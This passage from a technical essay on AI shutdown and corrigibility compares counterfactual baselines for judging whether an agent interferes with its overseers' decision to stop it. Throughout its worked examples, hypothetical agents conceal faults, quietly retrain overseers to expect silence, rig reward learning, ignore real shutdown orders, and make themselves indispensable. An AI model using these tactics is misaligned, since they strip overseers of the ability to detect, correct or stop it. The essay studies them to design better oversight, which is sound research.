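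That reasoning is sound when the agent chose to be silent. In the baseline, the modeller imposed the silence whether or not there was a fault, so the probability of a hidden fault after a clean audit is only 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. The overseers mistakenly treat the imposed silence as an observation of the agent's behaviour.

The best agents do worst under this baseline. An agent that never commits a fault, and truthfully reports this, has a shutdown rate of 0.05. Its baseline is 0.6 because the audit has no faults to find, so its gap is −0.55, worse than that of the agent that hides everything. An agent that sends no reports at all matches the baseline exactly, whatever it has been buying. If the limit ranks above the agent's task, as in the lexical ordering described earlier, the agent's safest course is to stop reporting.

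People may not be this suspicious in practice. In a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player held private information and could choose whether to disclose it to another. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so receivers should have treated silence as a bad sign. Many were not skeptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* describes a similar habit with alarms, using "reliance" for a person's tendency to trust that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds. People usually rely on smoke detectors correctly in this way every night.

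Overseers who rely on the agent in this way shut it down with probability 0.05 when they hear nothing from it and the audit finds nothing. The baseline is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135, the same as when every report is set to "all is well". The concealing agent therefore has a gap of zero, the best possible score, while the honest agent has a gap of +0.085, all of it from confessing.

In general, if σ is the chance of shutdown after silence and a clean audit, the baseline for an agent with this fault rate is 0.09 + 0.9σ. σ depends largely on the agent's own past behavior. If an agent has written every Friday for a year, a missed report is alarming, whereas overseers used to hearing only about problems will find a quiet week reassuring. An agent that slowly moved its overseers from weekly reports to reports only of problems could lower σ from 0.6 to 0.05, and the baseline from 0.63 to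 0.135, without ever sending a false report. That breaks Farquhar and colleagues' requirement (see the previous section) that the default must not depend on anything the agent's actions affect. A firm could meet the requirement by setting a fixed reporting schedule itself and refusing the agent's suggestions for streamlining it.

### Stand-in reports

Another source can supply a message so that the overseers have no silence to interpret. Suppose the firm has a simple monitoring program that notices 80% of faults, independently of the audit, and never raises a false alarm. Suppose also that the overseers treat its reports as they would treat the agent's. They then miss a fault only when both the audit and the monitor miss it, which happens to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of all faults. The baseline is

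0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.203

The honest agent's gap is +0.017, which is within the tolerance, and the concealing agent's is −0.068, which is well outside it. This is a good result from cheap equipment, but it depends on the monitor having the right faults of its own. Small changes to the monitor are enough to spoil it:

| The monitor | P_base(H = 1) | Gap for the honest agent | Gap for the concealing agent |
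|---|---|---|---|
| Notices 80% of faults, independently of the audit | 0.203 | +0.017 | −0.068 |
| Notices 80% of faults, including every fault the audit finds | 0.186 | +0.034 | −0.051 |
| Notices 80% of faults, independently of the audit, and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean occasions | 0.271 | −0.051 | −0.136 |
| Notices nothing | 0.135 | +0.085 | 0 |

The same honest agent looks as if it is provoking its own shutdown when compared with a monitor that duplicates the audit, and as if it is suppressing the shutdown when compared with a monitor that is quick to raise alarms. Any stand-in's conduct becomes part of the standard, so a firm that judges an agent this way is partly judging how the agent compares with the monitor.

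Armstrong and Levinstein came to stand-ins from a different direction. Their penalty on impact would stop an AI from sending any useful message, so they looked for a way to allow one. They suppose that the AI is to send a message O, and that a separate system sends a random message if the AI never comes on. Any particular message then has some chance of appearing in both worlds. Their penalty becomes

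R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | not-X, O)|

which compares the world where the AI sent O with the world where the random system happened to send the same O. The content of the message is the same on both sides and drops out of the penalty, while anything else the AI did still counts. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this does nothing to make O safe. It closes the AI's other routes of influence and leaves all the danger in the message.

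That tradeoff is reasonable for an AI whose purpose is to give answers, but it would be a poor one for a limit on interference with shutdown, where the worry is the message itself. Suppose the concealing agent reports that all is well, and a random system produces the same words about the same purchases. The overseers read identical messages and shut the agent down with probability 0.135 in both cases, so the gap is zero. Random messages are useful here only if the comparison lets the content vary, and then the baseline depends on how overseers react to gibberish.

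The next proposal is closer to the purchasing monitor. Coherent text would still reveal that the AI had come on, so the box would hold a stand-in that can also write coherently: a chatbot, a weaker AI, a simulated human brain, a selection of messages from the internet, or a real person. But an AI that is penalised for differing from the stand-in has a reason to imitate it perfectly and do nothing more.

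An agent under a limit on interference would have the same reason. If it confesses a share h of its faults, its shutdown rate is 0.135 + 0.085h. With the monitor's baseline of 0.203 and a tolerance of 0.02, it complies as long as h is at least about 0.56, so it may hide more than two faults in five. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 makes matters worse, because a fully honest agent then breaks the limit and has to hide at least 8% of its faults to comply. The monitor misses faults regardless of how serious they are, whereas an agent hiding the same share could choose which ones to hide.

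To keep the AI from just imitating a stand-in, Armstrong and Levinstein hold fixed a later judgment of the AI's message instead of the message's content. In their example, people want stock market advice, and if they have multiplied their fortune by ten after a year, they announce that the advice was good. The AI then has to keep the world close to one in which a stand-in gave advice that turned out equally well. A stand-in that picks one of a thousand stocks at random would give such advice one time in a thousand. The AI acts as a "probability pump", giving the best advice the stand-in might have given anyway.

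For shutdown, the corresponding judgment could be a thorough later audit that confirms whether each report was accurate, with only the accurate reports used in the comparison. The monitor's reports are accurate on 96% of occasions, and the shutdown rate on those is (0.16 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) / 0.96, or about 0.192. The concealing agent's reports are accurate only when there is no fault, so its rate is 0.05, and the gap of −0.142 is easy to detect. The honest agent's reports are always accurate, and its rate is 0.22. Its gap of +0.028 is slightly outside the tolerance, because excluding the monitor's mistakes also excludes some of the occasions with faults. The method handles concealment better than it handles the imperfect stand-in, and it needs the thorough audit that the firm lacked.

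### Oracles that earn a reward only when nobody reads them

The remaining option is to withhold real messages at random. The idea comes from work on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from the worry that an oracle can still affect the world through its answers. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions could make a self-fulfilling prediction. In the paper's more pessimistic model, at least one possible answer would persuade people to let the oracle out, and the oracle gets the most reward by giving it.

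Their counterfactual oracle works as follows.

1. Someone asks the oracle for the value of a measurable quantity F, and it produces an answer o.
2. With a small probability there is an *erasure event*, E. Nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits, measures F and rewards the oracle according to how close o was.
3. Otherwise the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer.

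The reward is therefore I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as the negative squared error −(F − o)², whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Since the oracle is scored only if nobody reads its answer, its best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads it. An answer that would persuade people to release the oracle earns nothing, because the oracle has already finished by the time anyone reads it.

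Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When the public saw it, each company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. As training went on, the network's error fell to zero when the prediction was erased but not when the public saw it, because the network was predicting what profits would have been if nobody had read its answer.

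*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the oracle's answer and one in which they don't. The oracle's reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer. Because there is no causal path from the actual world to the reward, the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes training as switching between a "read mode", where the reward is always zero, and a "reward mode", where nobody reads the answer.

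People can ask only questions with a definite, measurable outcome, because the automatic system has to be able to score the answer during an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answers to this are useful only if someone tests the treatment whenever an answer is erased. The question "Will the overseers shut the agent down today?" easily meets the requirement because the console records the decision, but "Did the agent influence them improperly?" does not.

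They also insist that nobody ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If people would do so, the first oracle predicts what happens when they read the second oracle's answer, which may be as manipulative as the first oracle's would have been. They want E(F | E₁, E₂), where both answers have been erased, but the first oracle gives E(F | E₁). Overseers whose weekly report failed to arrive would be tempted to do this by asking another copy of the same agent for a summary, which recreates the problem of replacement systems with a single message. If the copy conceals faults, the overseers hear that all is well and the baseline drops to 0.135, whatever they would have concluded from the silence.

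The oracle is indifferent to what people do after reading its answer because it has already stopped by then and has no other source of reward. This is not true of most agents. The purchasing agent, for example, keeps working and gets more reward if its overseers leave it running. Scoring its reports only on withheld occasions would give it a reason to be accurate, but its reward from purchasing would still give it a reason to reassure its overseers. Someone would have to remove that second reason separately, for example by cutting the path through the reports as in the previous section.

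### Erasing the message only in the agent's model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gets a similar effect without withholding anything. Its agent learns a model of the real world, edits a copy of it, works out which action would do best in the copy, and takes that action in the real world. In the oracle version, the action is to show an answer on a computer screen, and in the edited copy people always see a blank screen. The oracle therefore gives the answer that would be most accurate if people always saw a blank screen, although real people read every answer.

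This is attractive for overseers because they never miss a report. But the system has to predict how people respond to a blank screen when its records contain no blank screens. Holtman points out that random erasures solve this problem in Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, because they act as experiments that supply the missing data. Holtman's alternative is to use past occasions when people received an answer to a different question, and that answer told them nothing about the current question.

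For shutdown, that would mean looking at weeks when the purchasing agent wrote only about delivery dates. The overseers learned nothing about faults in those weeks, and the firm could count how often they shut the agent down. But a report about deliveries probably reassures overseers more than a blank screen does, so the estimate would lean toward σ = 0.05. Without better data, the baseline could be anywhere between 0.135 and 0.63, and the agent itself would have worked it out. Holtman also keeps the warning about second oracles, that the answers become hard to interpret if the imagined people routinely consult another system when their screen is blank.

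Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the whole family of designs. A person who asks "how likely is this, assuming I never learn your answer?" already knows they will read the answer, so the assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what that person comes to believe, the answer describes a situation that won't occur. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's company example, anyone who read the predictions would find the actual profits 30% higher than predicted.

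This matters a great deal to someone who wants a forecast, but less for a baseline, which is supposed to describe a world the overseers are not in. But Heitzig's alternative shows how hard it is to avoid an assumption about what happens when the oracle is silent. It lets the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of one, and chooses the smallest set that stays correct however readers narrow it down. Every such set must contain f(∅), the probability of the event if the oracle gives an empty answer. Heitzig treats an empty answer as a refusal to answer, and so as a baseline with no information.

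In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely a startup is to succeed. Announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that probability correct, though 0.8 only precariously. The example sets the chance of success after a refusal to answer at 0.4. Because 0.4 is below 0.8, the smallest set contains 0.1 and leaves out 0.9. The founder's reaction to hearing nothing therefore determines which future the oracle mentions, and Heitzig takes that reaction as given.

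### Measuring the baseline

A firm can withhold reports at random to observe how overseers react when one is missing, instead of assuming their reaction. The agent writes every report as usual, but on occasions chosen by a random draw that it cannot see, the firm doesn't deliver the report. The shutdown rate on those occasions is P_base(H = 1).

If the overseers know about the scheme, silence also stops being evidence against the agent. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden fault is one in nine. Overseers who respond in proportion to that chance shut the agent down with probability 0.05 + 0.85/9, or about 0.144, so the baseline is 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.144 = 0.22. This equals the honest agent's rate because overseers who judge probabilities correctly estimate the chance of a fault at 0.2 on average, however much they learn. Information moves their individual estimates up or down without changing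 the average, so a proportional response always averages 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.22. Only misleading these overseers changes that average, so for them the gap measures only deception.

Real overseers may not respond in proportion to the chance of a fault. If they ignore a one-in-nine chance and act only when a fault is more likely than not, the baseline returns to 0.135 and the honest agent's average effect to +0.085. Even if they do respond in proportion, the average effect is zero only because opposite effects cancel over many occasions. When the audit misses a fault, the honest agent's report raises the chance of shutdown from 0.144 to 0.9, and when there is no fault, it lowers the chance from 0.144 to 0.05. A comparison made occasion by occasion, which earlier proved necessary for catching an agent that chooses when auditors visit, would find the honest agent exerting influence nearly all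 the time.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that was very close to this, but with judges. Court staff calculated a risk score for everyone who had just been arrested but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. When the score was available, the judge released 705 of 948 people on a signed promise to return, compared with 705 of 943 when it was not. The score had little overall effect on the decisions, and measuring that effect required no theory of what the judge would have done without it. The judge still had a police affidavit in every case and sometimes heard from lawyers about the arrestee's circumstances. Since half of all cases came without a score, its absence could hardly look like a bad sign about any one person.

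How often the firm withholds reports affects what it measures, though. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that people follow advice more readily when they see it more often, and less readily when it raises too many alarms or makes too many mistakes. If the first effect holds, a judge who sees a score half the time pays less attention to it than one who always sees it, so the trial understates the effect of always providing it. Raji and Liu simulated this with the Wisconsin data. Changing how often simulated judges saw the score altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulation assumed how judges would behave, so it indicates only how large the error could be.

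Their suggested remedy is to randomise by decision-maker, so that some always receive the advice and others never do. For shutdown, this would mean that overseers in some offices never hear from the agent. They would probably do more checking themselves, so the baseline would reflect a better audit. If instead a report went missing only once in ten thousand weeks, its absence would cause alarm. The two-stage start signal in *humans get different counterfactuals* suggests having reports go missing at a rate, such as one in a hundred, that people know about and have planned for.

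Withholding reports leaves some faults undetected. Estimating a baseline of 0.22 to within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 1,650 withheld reports, and in about 165 of those cases an honest agent tried to confess a fault that the audit missed. A developer with thousands of customers might accept this, but a firm with one purchasing agent would never collect enough data.

Medical statisticians face the same trade-off. A score that predicts disease prompts doctors to treat patients with high scores, which prevents some of the disease, so a new score fitted to the resulting records will understate the danger. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose calculating no score for a random group of patients and fitting the new score to them. If the group is too small, the new score is inaccurate for everyone, and if it is too large,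 many patients go without the benefit. They prove that with a suitable group size, the total loss can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) for a population of N, so a population eight times as large would have only four times the loss. They argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be the less ethical choice, since it spreads the error over the whole population. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) is more cautious about consent. It accepts that there can be a case for holding patients out without their consent when the predicted outcome would cause no immediate serious harm and the patients are not already in a compromised position.

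A report of an unauthorized payment that the firm can recover passes that test. A report that the agent has copied itself to an outside server fails it, and no sensible firm would withhold that report to improve an estimate. The firm could exempt urgent warnings, but the overseers would then infer from silence that nothing urgent had happened. If the agent decides what is urgent, it also decides which of its reports the firm can withhold.

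Even if the baseline is measured perfectly, every useful warning counts as influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design is an oracle that can only choose from a short list of safe answers, one of which is a blank. They recommend asking it questions whose best answer would be the same whether people received that answer or the blank. A confession to an overseer is the opposite, because it is worth sending only because the overseer will act differently after reading it.

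The rate of shutdown also does not distinguish true confessions from invented ones. Suppose an agent hides every real fault, but confesses to an invented one on one in eight of the occasions when it has committed no fault. Its shutdown rate is 0.09 + 0.005 + 0.8 × (0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.05) = 0.22, the same as the honest agent's, so the two have the same gap under any baseline the firm measures. But the overseers make better decisions about the honest agent, shutting it down on 90% of the occasions when it has committed a fault, compared with 47.5% for the inventive agent. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, judge advice by whether it makes decisions more accurate, and found that risk scores did not improve a judge's decisions to impose cash bail. Applying their measure to shutdown requires knowing when the overseers should have shut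 the agent down.

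## Obeying the order the overseers would have given

So far the counterfactual decision has served only to measure the agent's influence on its overseers. The agent could instead be designed to follow that decision. It would then stop whenever its overseers would have ordered it to without its influence, whatever they actually order. Such an agent gains nothing by changing its overseers' minds, but their actual orders no longer determine whether it stops.

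*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction for people's preferences rather than for shutdown. One kind of AI pursues the preferences people would have had without it. The other pursues the preferences people actually have, but may act only in ways that leave those preferences to develop as they would have without it. The first kind can badly override what people want. In one example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

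### Learning a goal without steering it

The fullest account of using the counterfactual as an instruction comes from research on agents that learn their goals. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that is still learning its reward function, the rule that scores its results, while it acts to get a high score. Such an agent may influence what it learns so that it ends up with a goal that is easy to achieve. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. A banker's career scores 10 and a doctor's scores 1.

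They describe a learning process by P(R | h), the probability of each reward function R given the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. The process is *riggable* if the agent's behavior can change the reward function it should expect to end up with. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's history is only evidence about those facts. If the parents will name the same career, but the child doesn't know which, asking either of them reveals the answer.

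An agent with a riggable process may give up reward to get the lesson it wants. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 point in either career. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking its father. But asking her is the worse choice by the standards of both banking and medicine.

A process can also pass a test of averages and still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. The chance that it ends up being rewarded for a white victory is one half whether or not it reverses the rule, so the process is not riggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A limit on the gap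 between two shutdown rates is also a test of averages, and the agent that hid its real faults and confessed to invented ones passed it in a similar way.

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss shutdown, but their framework covers it if "carry on with the task" and "shut down" are treated as two reward functions and the overseers' order determines which one applies. This process is riggable because the agent's reports affect the order.

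### The message in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their solution with three instructions to a new agent. It could pursue the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the goal that someone will write there in an hour, or the goal that someone would have written there in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can no longer affect the first goal, but it can write the second itself. The third is uninfluenceable, like the first. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what someone would have written if the agent had stayed off.

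The third instruction raises the question of who would have written that message, and why. People write goals in envelopes for an agent to read, so with no agent running they would probably have left the envelope empty. A household might still write "tidy the kitchen", because the kitchen needs tidying anyway. Nobody would write "shut this agent down", for the reason given by the presupposition objection. An agent would never stop if it took an empty envelope to mean "carry on", and would never start if it took it to mean "stop". *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) compares this family of methods to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier suggestion that designers hide an envelope containing the AI's goal. That version avoids the difficulty because the designers have already written the message.

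The formal construction avoids it in a different way:

1. Choose a default policy π, a fixed rule for how the agent acts.
2. For each possible environment μ, work out which histories the agent would have if it followed π there.
3. Apply the original learning process to those histories and average the results.

In symbols,

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

The agent's actual behavior doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The agent can learn which environment it is in from its real-world observations, but those observations cannot change its goal in that environment.

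A history here is a list of the agent's own actions and observations, so the formula requires a running agent. It calculates what people would have written if the agent had followed π, not what they would have written "if we had not turned you on". Even if π is a policy of doing nothing, someone has switched the agent on. Applied to shutdown, this counterfactual is a form of partial absence, in which the overseers' decision has a defined value.

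### The default policy in the experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a small grid. The agent can step north to collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or south to collect a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Its father is one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Until it asks a parent, the agent treats the two careers as equally likely to be correct.

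The standard agent learns its career from the first parent it reaches. The counterfactual agent follows the answer it would have received under a default policy of walking east three times, which takes it to its mother. Each agent was trained 1,000 times in each setting with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of actions by trial and error. The table gives the reward for the best policy each agent learned, with the mother's answer counted as correct.

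| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but it has to walk over and hear it before the answer counts. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second row, the standard agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids both and takes the money. It credits itself with 4.9 points, which is half of the banker's 10 minus the 0.1 penalty for a step, but its true reward is −0.1. This is close to the worry about shutdown, since the agent scores well by its own estimate by preventing an unwelcome instruction from arriving.

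The default policy in these experiments is to go and ask. A default that never reached a parent would leave the two careers equally likely in every setting. Under the same rules, the counterfactual agent would then take the money when both parents would have said "doctor", and earn −0.1 like the standard agent. The benefit therefore comes from imagining an agent that gets an answer, which an absent agent would not.

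Everitt, Hutter and colleagues make a similar choice in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward function wrongly favors rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects the function. The agent can also alter the function itself. A standard agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The counterfactual agent has a default policy of going to the user and staying there. It predicts that under this policy the user would have told it to gather diamonds, so it gathers them.

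These results depend on choosing a good default. Armstrong and colleagues count the mother's answer as correct because the default policy asks her, so their experiments don't test whether she is the right person to ask. Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent can't ask for the particular information it needs, because only information it would have received under the default counts. They suggest a default policy that seeks out knowledge. For shutdown, the nearest equivalent is a default policy that tells the overseers everything relevant.

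### Real orders that the agent ignores

Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent may ignore a real update to its goal if the user would not have made that update under the default policy. They were writing about changes to a reward function, but an agent could ignore a real shutdown order for the same reason.

Suppose the honest purchasing agent obeys the order its overseers would have given if they had heard nothing from it and had not held its silence against it. This counterfactual is the baseline of 0.135 from the previous section. As before, the same random draw decides how strict the overseers are that day in both worlds.

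| What happens | Probability of a real order | Probability that they would also have given it without the report | Probability that the agent ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, and the audit finds it | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Fault, and the audit misses it | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.085 |
| No fault | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.135 | 0.085 |

The agent ignores 0.085 / 0.22, or about 39%, of the orders it receives. The ignored orders all concern real faults that the overseers know about only because the agent told them, and it ignores about 94% of such orders. A confession almost never leads to a shutdown, so the agent has no reason to hide a fault, and its overseers are very well informed but can rarely act on what it tells them.

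Other defaults give the honest agent different instructions:

| Default policy | Real orders ignored | Chance that the agent shuts down without an order |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, not held against the agent | 39% | 0 |
| Silence, which makes the overseers suspicious | 14% | 0.44 |
| Honest reports on the agent's own purchases | None | 0 |
| Careful purchasing with no faults, honestly reported | 77% | 0 |

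If silence makes the overseers suspicious, the agent shuts itself down on 44% of occasions when nobody has asked it to. The default in the last row is the worst at getting orders obeyed, although it looks the most responsible. Overseers would rarely have stopped an agent that made no mistakes, so the real agent ignores nearly every order that its mistakes provoke. Armstrong and colleagues' construction leads naturally to this row because their default policy fixes everything the agent does, including its purchases.

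Only a default of honest reports on the agent's own purchases gives the right result in every case. An honest agent with that default is obeying its real orders, so the counterfactual adds nothing. The counterfactual would matter for an agent that conceals its purchases, which would have to shut itself down whenever its overseers would have stopped it had they known the truth. The developer would then be relying on an agent that deceives its overseers to work out honestly what they would have done.

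Errors in that calculation are hard to correct. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the agent has an accurate model of the world. An agent that underestimated its overseers' strictness would ignore even more orders. Ordering it to stop would not help, because it treats an order only as evidence about what they would have ordered.

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that counterfactual policies don't help when people need "actual control over the agent, in the actual world". Their example is a robot that is supposed to give wristbands only to adults at a concert and later sell drinks to anyone wearing one. It gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. One solution is to reward it for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had checked everybody's ID, whether or not they have one now.

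Their alternative is the "causal counterfactual". Human staff check the ID of a random 1% of customers, and the robot's reward for serving drinks depends only on those customers. Since the robot often can't tell whom the staff have checked, it does best to treat everyone as if they had been checked.

For shutdown, a device could very rarely issue its own order to stop or carry on, whatever the overseers thought. The agent's reward would depend only on how it responded to the device's orders. If it couldn't tell these from its overseers' orders, it would do best to obey them all. It would also gain nothing by persuading its overseers to give a particular order, because they have no influence on the device. This works only while the agent can't block the device or find out when it has acted. If the agent learned that an order had come from its overseers, it would gain nothing by obeying.

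### Obeying the real order and limiting the influence on it

Making an agent's instructions impossible for it to influence conflicts directly with letting people give it new ones. Armstrong and colleagues note that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. A shutdown order is useful because overseers can give it at any time, in response to what they have just learned.

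The remedy is to have the agent always obey the real order and to use the counterfactual only to limit its influence on that order. In the running example, the agent would then obey every order. This matches the second kind of AI that Carroll and colleagues describe, which follows people's actual preferences under a constraint. They warn that the constraint can be too strict. In most of their examples, if the AI's influence has to match that of an AI that does nothing, the only optimal behavior is to do nothing.

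Obeying real orders doesn't fix the problems caused by a bad baseline. Suppose the developer measures influence against silence that the overseers don't hold against the agent, and lets the agent change the chance of shutdown by at most 0.02 in either direction. Confessing every fault would raise that chance by 0.085, so the honest agent can confess only about 24% of its faults. It is then shut down with probability 0.155, not much more than the 0.135 for an agent that follows the counterfactual order. The agent that obeys real orders still has the advantage that its confessions have their full effect and that overseers who notice the problem can stop it and change the baseline.

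The one-sided limit that follows from Thorstad's view would let the honest agent confess everything, but the concealing agent would still count as complying when measured against the same baseline. Using honest reports on the agent's own conduct as the baseline gives the right result in both cases, as it did earlier, and both agents obey every order they receive.

Some existing designs already give the counterfactual this smaller role. Nayebi's puts deference first. The agent loses points if it disables the off-switch and acts, or if it shuts itself down, and gains points if it waits for the human's decision. The imagined inaction appears only in a lower-ranked penalty on side effects, so it never determines whether the agent stops. Nayebi proves that, in a one-round model, the best policy is always to wait when that option is available. However, the truthfulness term has a gap, because it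 gives full marks if every statement the agent makes is true, even if the agent makes none. The purchasing agent would lose marks for reporting that all is well after a fault, but not for staying silent.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes which counterfactual the agent uses. The agent can refuse an update, including a shutdown, at no cost. It scores each possible action by how well its original goal would fare if it refused, then adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

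score = value of the action if the agent refuses updates + δ if it accepts them

The first term assumes that the agent will refuse a request, so the agent would waste effort by going out of its way to prevent one. The agent accepts requests because accepting earns the bonus. In a grid where one tile may trigger a shutdown request, the agent walks straight across to its target without detouring to the button that disables requests, and it stops if a request comes. Hudson proves that, up to the first request, the agent performs no worse than it would under the original goal.

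This works only if preventing a request lowers the agent's score, as Hudson notes, and lying in a report may not lower it. If the purchasing agent's work is worth 10, confessing and concealing both score 10 + δ, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. A separate limit on influence, measured against honest reports, could break the tie.

Everitt and colleagues propose a design that keeps the counterfactual instruction but lets people turn it off. It builds on a type of agent that plans as though it will keep its present goal and control its future actions, even though people may change that goal. Because its plans ignore such changes, this type of agent has no reason to prevent them or bring them about. The proposed agent learns its goal counterfactually but plans as though nobody will change the learning process. If the counterfactual method causes trouble, the user can replace it with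 one that always gives the agent its current reward function.

This keeps an advantage of counterfactual learning because the agent can still prepare for corrections it expects, for example by avoiding actions that would be hard to undo. The guarantee depends on the reward function affecting the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can see the function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to look more cooperative.

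For shutdown, the overseers would need two orders. The ordinary one would tell the agent to stop if they would have stopped it under the default policy. If the agent ignored that order after a confession, they would give the second, which tells it to follow what they actually say from now on. An agent that has sent money to the wrong supplier may do little more harm between the two orders, but one that is copying itself to an outside server could finish in that time. The agent must also obey the second order whenever the overseers actually give it. If it obeyed only when they would have given that order under the default policy, it would ignore the second order too, because there would have been no confession to prompt it.

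## Tests of interference that keep the agent in the comparison

Every baseline so far gives a figure for what the overseers would have decided, and that figure depends on what someone chose to remove and what they replaced it with. Other tests compare things that exist while the agent is running, such as the options of letting it continue and shutting it down. The presupposition objection doesn't affect these tests, because both sides of the comparison include the agent. But they measure something other than influence on the shutdown decision, so an agent that misleads its overseers can sometimes pass.

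### Whether overseers can stop the agent when they should

Carey and Everitt define a property called *shutdown instructability*. Let U be a measure of how well things go for the people concerned, and let H = 1 be an order to shut down, as before. The agent must meet three conditions:

- *Obedience*: under do(H = 1), it shuts down with probability 1.
- *Vigilance*: it ensures that its overseers order a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect a lower U from its actual behavior than from a shutdown. They may also order shutdowns that they don't need.
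- *Caution*: the expected value of U if it shuts down is at least zero.

An agent that meets all three leaves people with an expected U of at least zero. Whenever carrying on would be worse than shutting down, vigilant overseers order a shutdown and the agent obeys. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. The agent therefore does at least as well overall as one that always shuts down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down gives an expected U of at least zero. Obedience alone isn't enough, since Nayebi shows that an agent can meet Soares and colleagues' shutdown requirements and still leave people worse off.

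The same conditions are closely related to non-obstruction, which earlier compared switching an AI on with leaving it off. Carey and Everitt instead compare the agent's actual behavior with its shutting down. An agent passes their test if people would do at least as well with its actual behavior, even if their values changed and their orders changed to match. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it passes for every such change that doesn't make vigilant overseers careless. This version doesn't require imagining how people would react to a failed start, but it still depends on what they would do after a shutdown.

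The caution test is meant to catch an agent that makes itself indispensable. Suppose the purchasing agent moves the firm's supplier accounts into a format that only it can read, so that shutting it down would cost 60 and letting it run after a known fault would cost 40. Vigilant overseers would have no reason to stop it, but the agent fails the caution test because a shutdown leaves the firm below zero. The modeller decides what counts as zero, and a firm might reasonably set it at its position before it had the agent. This reintroduces a comparison with a world without the agent, but harmlessly, because the firm's profits have a value in that world even though the shutdown decision doesn't.

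Carey and Everitt don't apply the definition to concealment like that in the running example. The application here assumes that another month of the agent's work is worth 10 to the firm if the agent has committed no fault, and costs the firm L if it has. Shutting it down is worth 0. The table shows how often the overseers fail to order a shutdown they should order, given what they know and how the agent behaves.

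| Cost of keeping a faulty agent (L) | Honest agent | Concealing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.865 |

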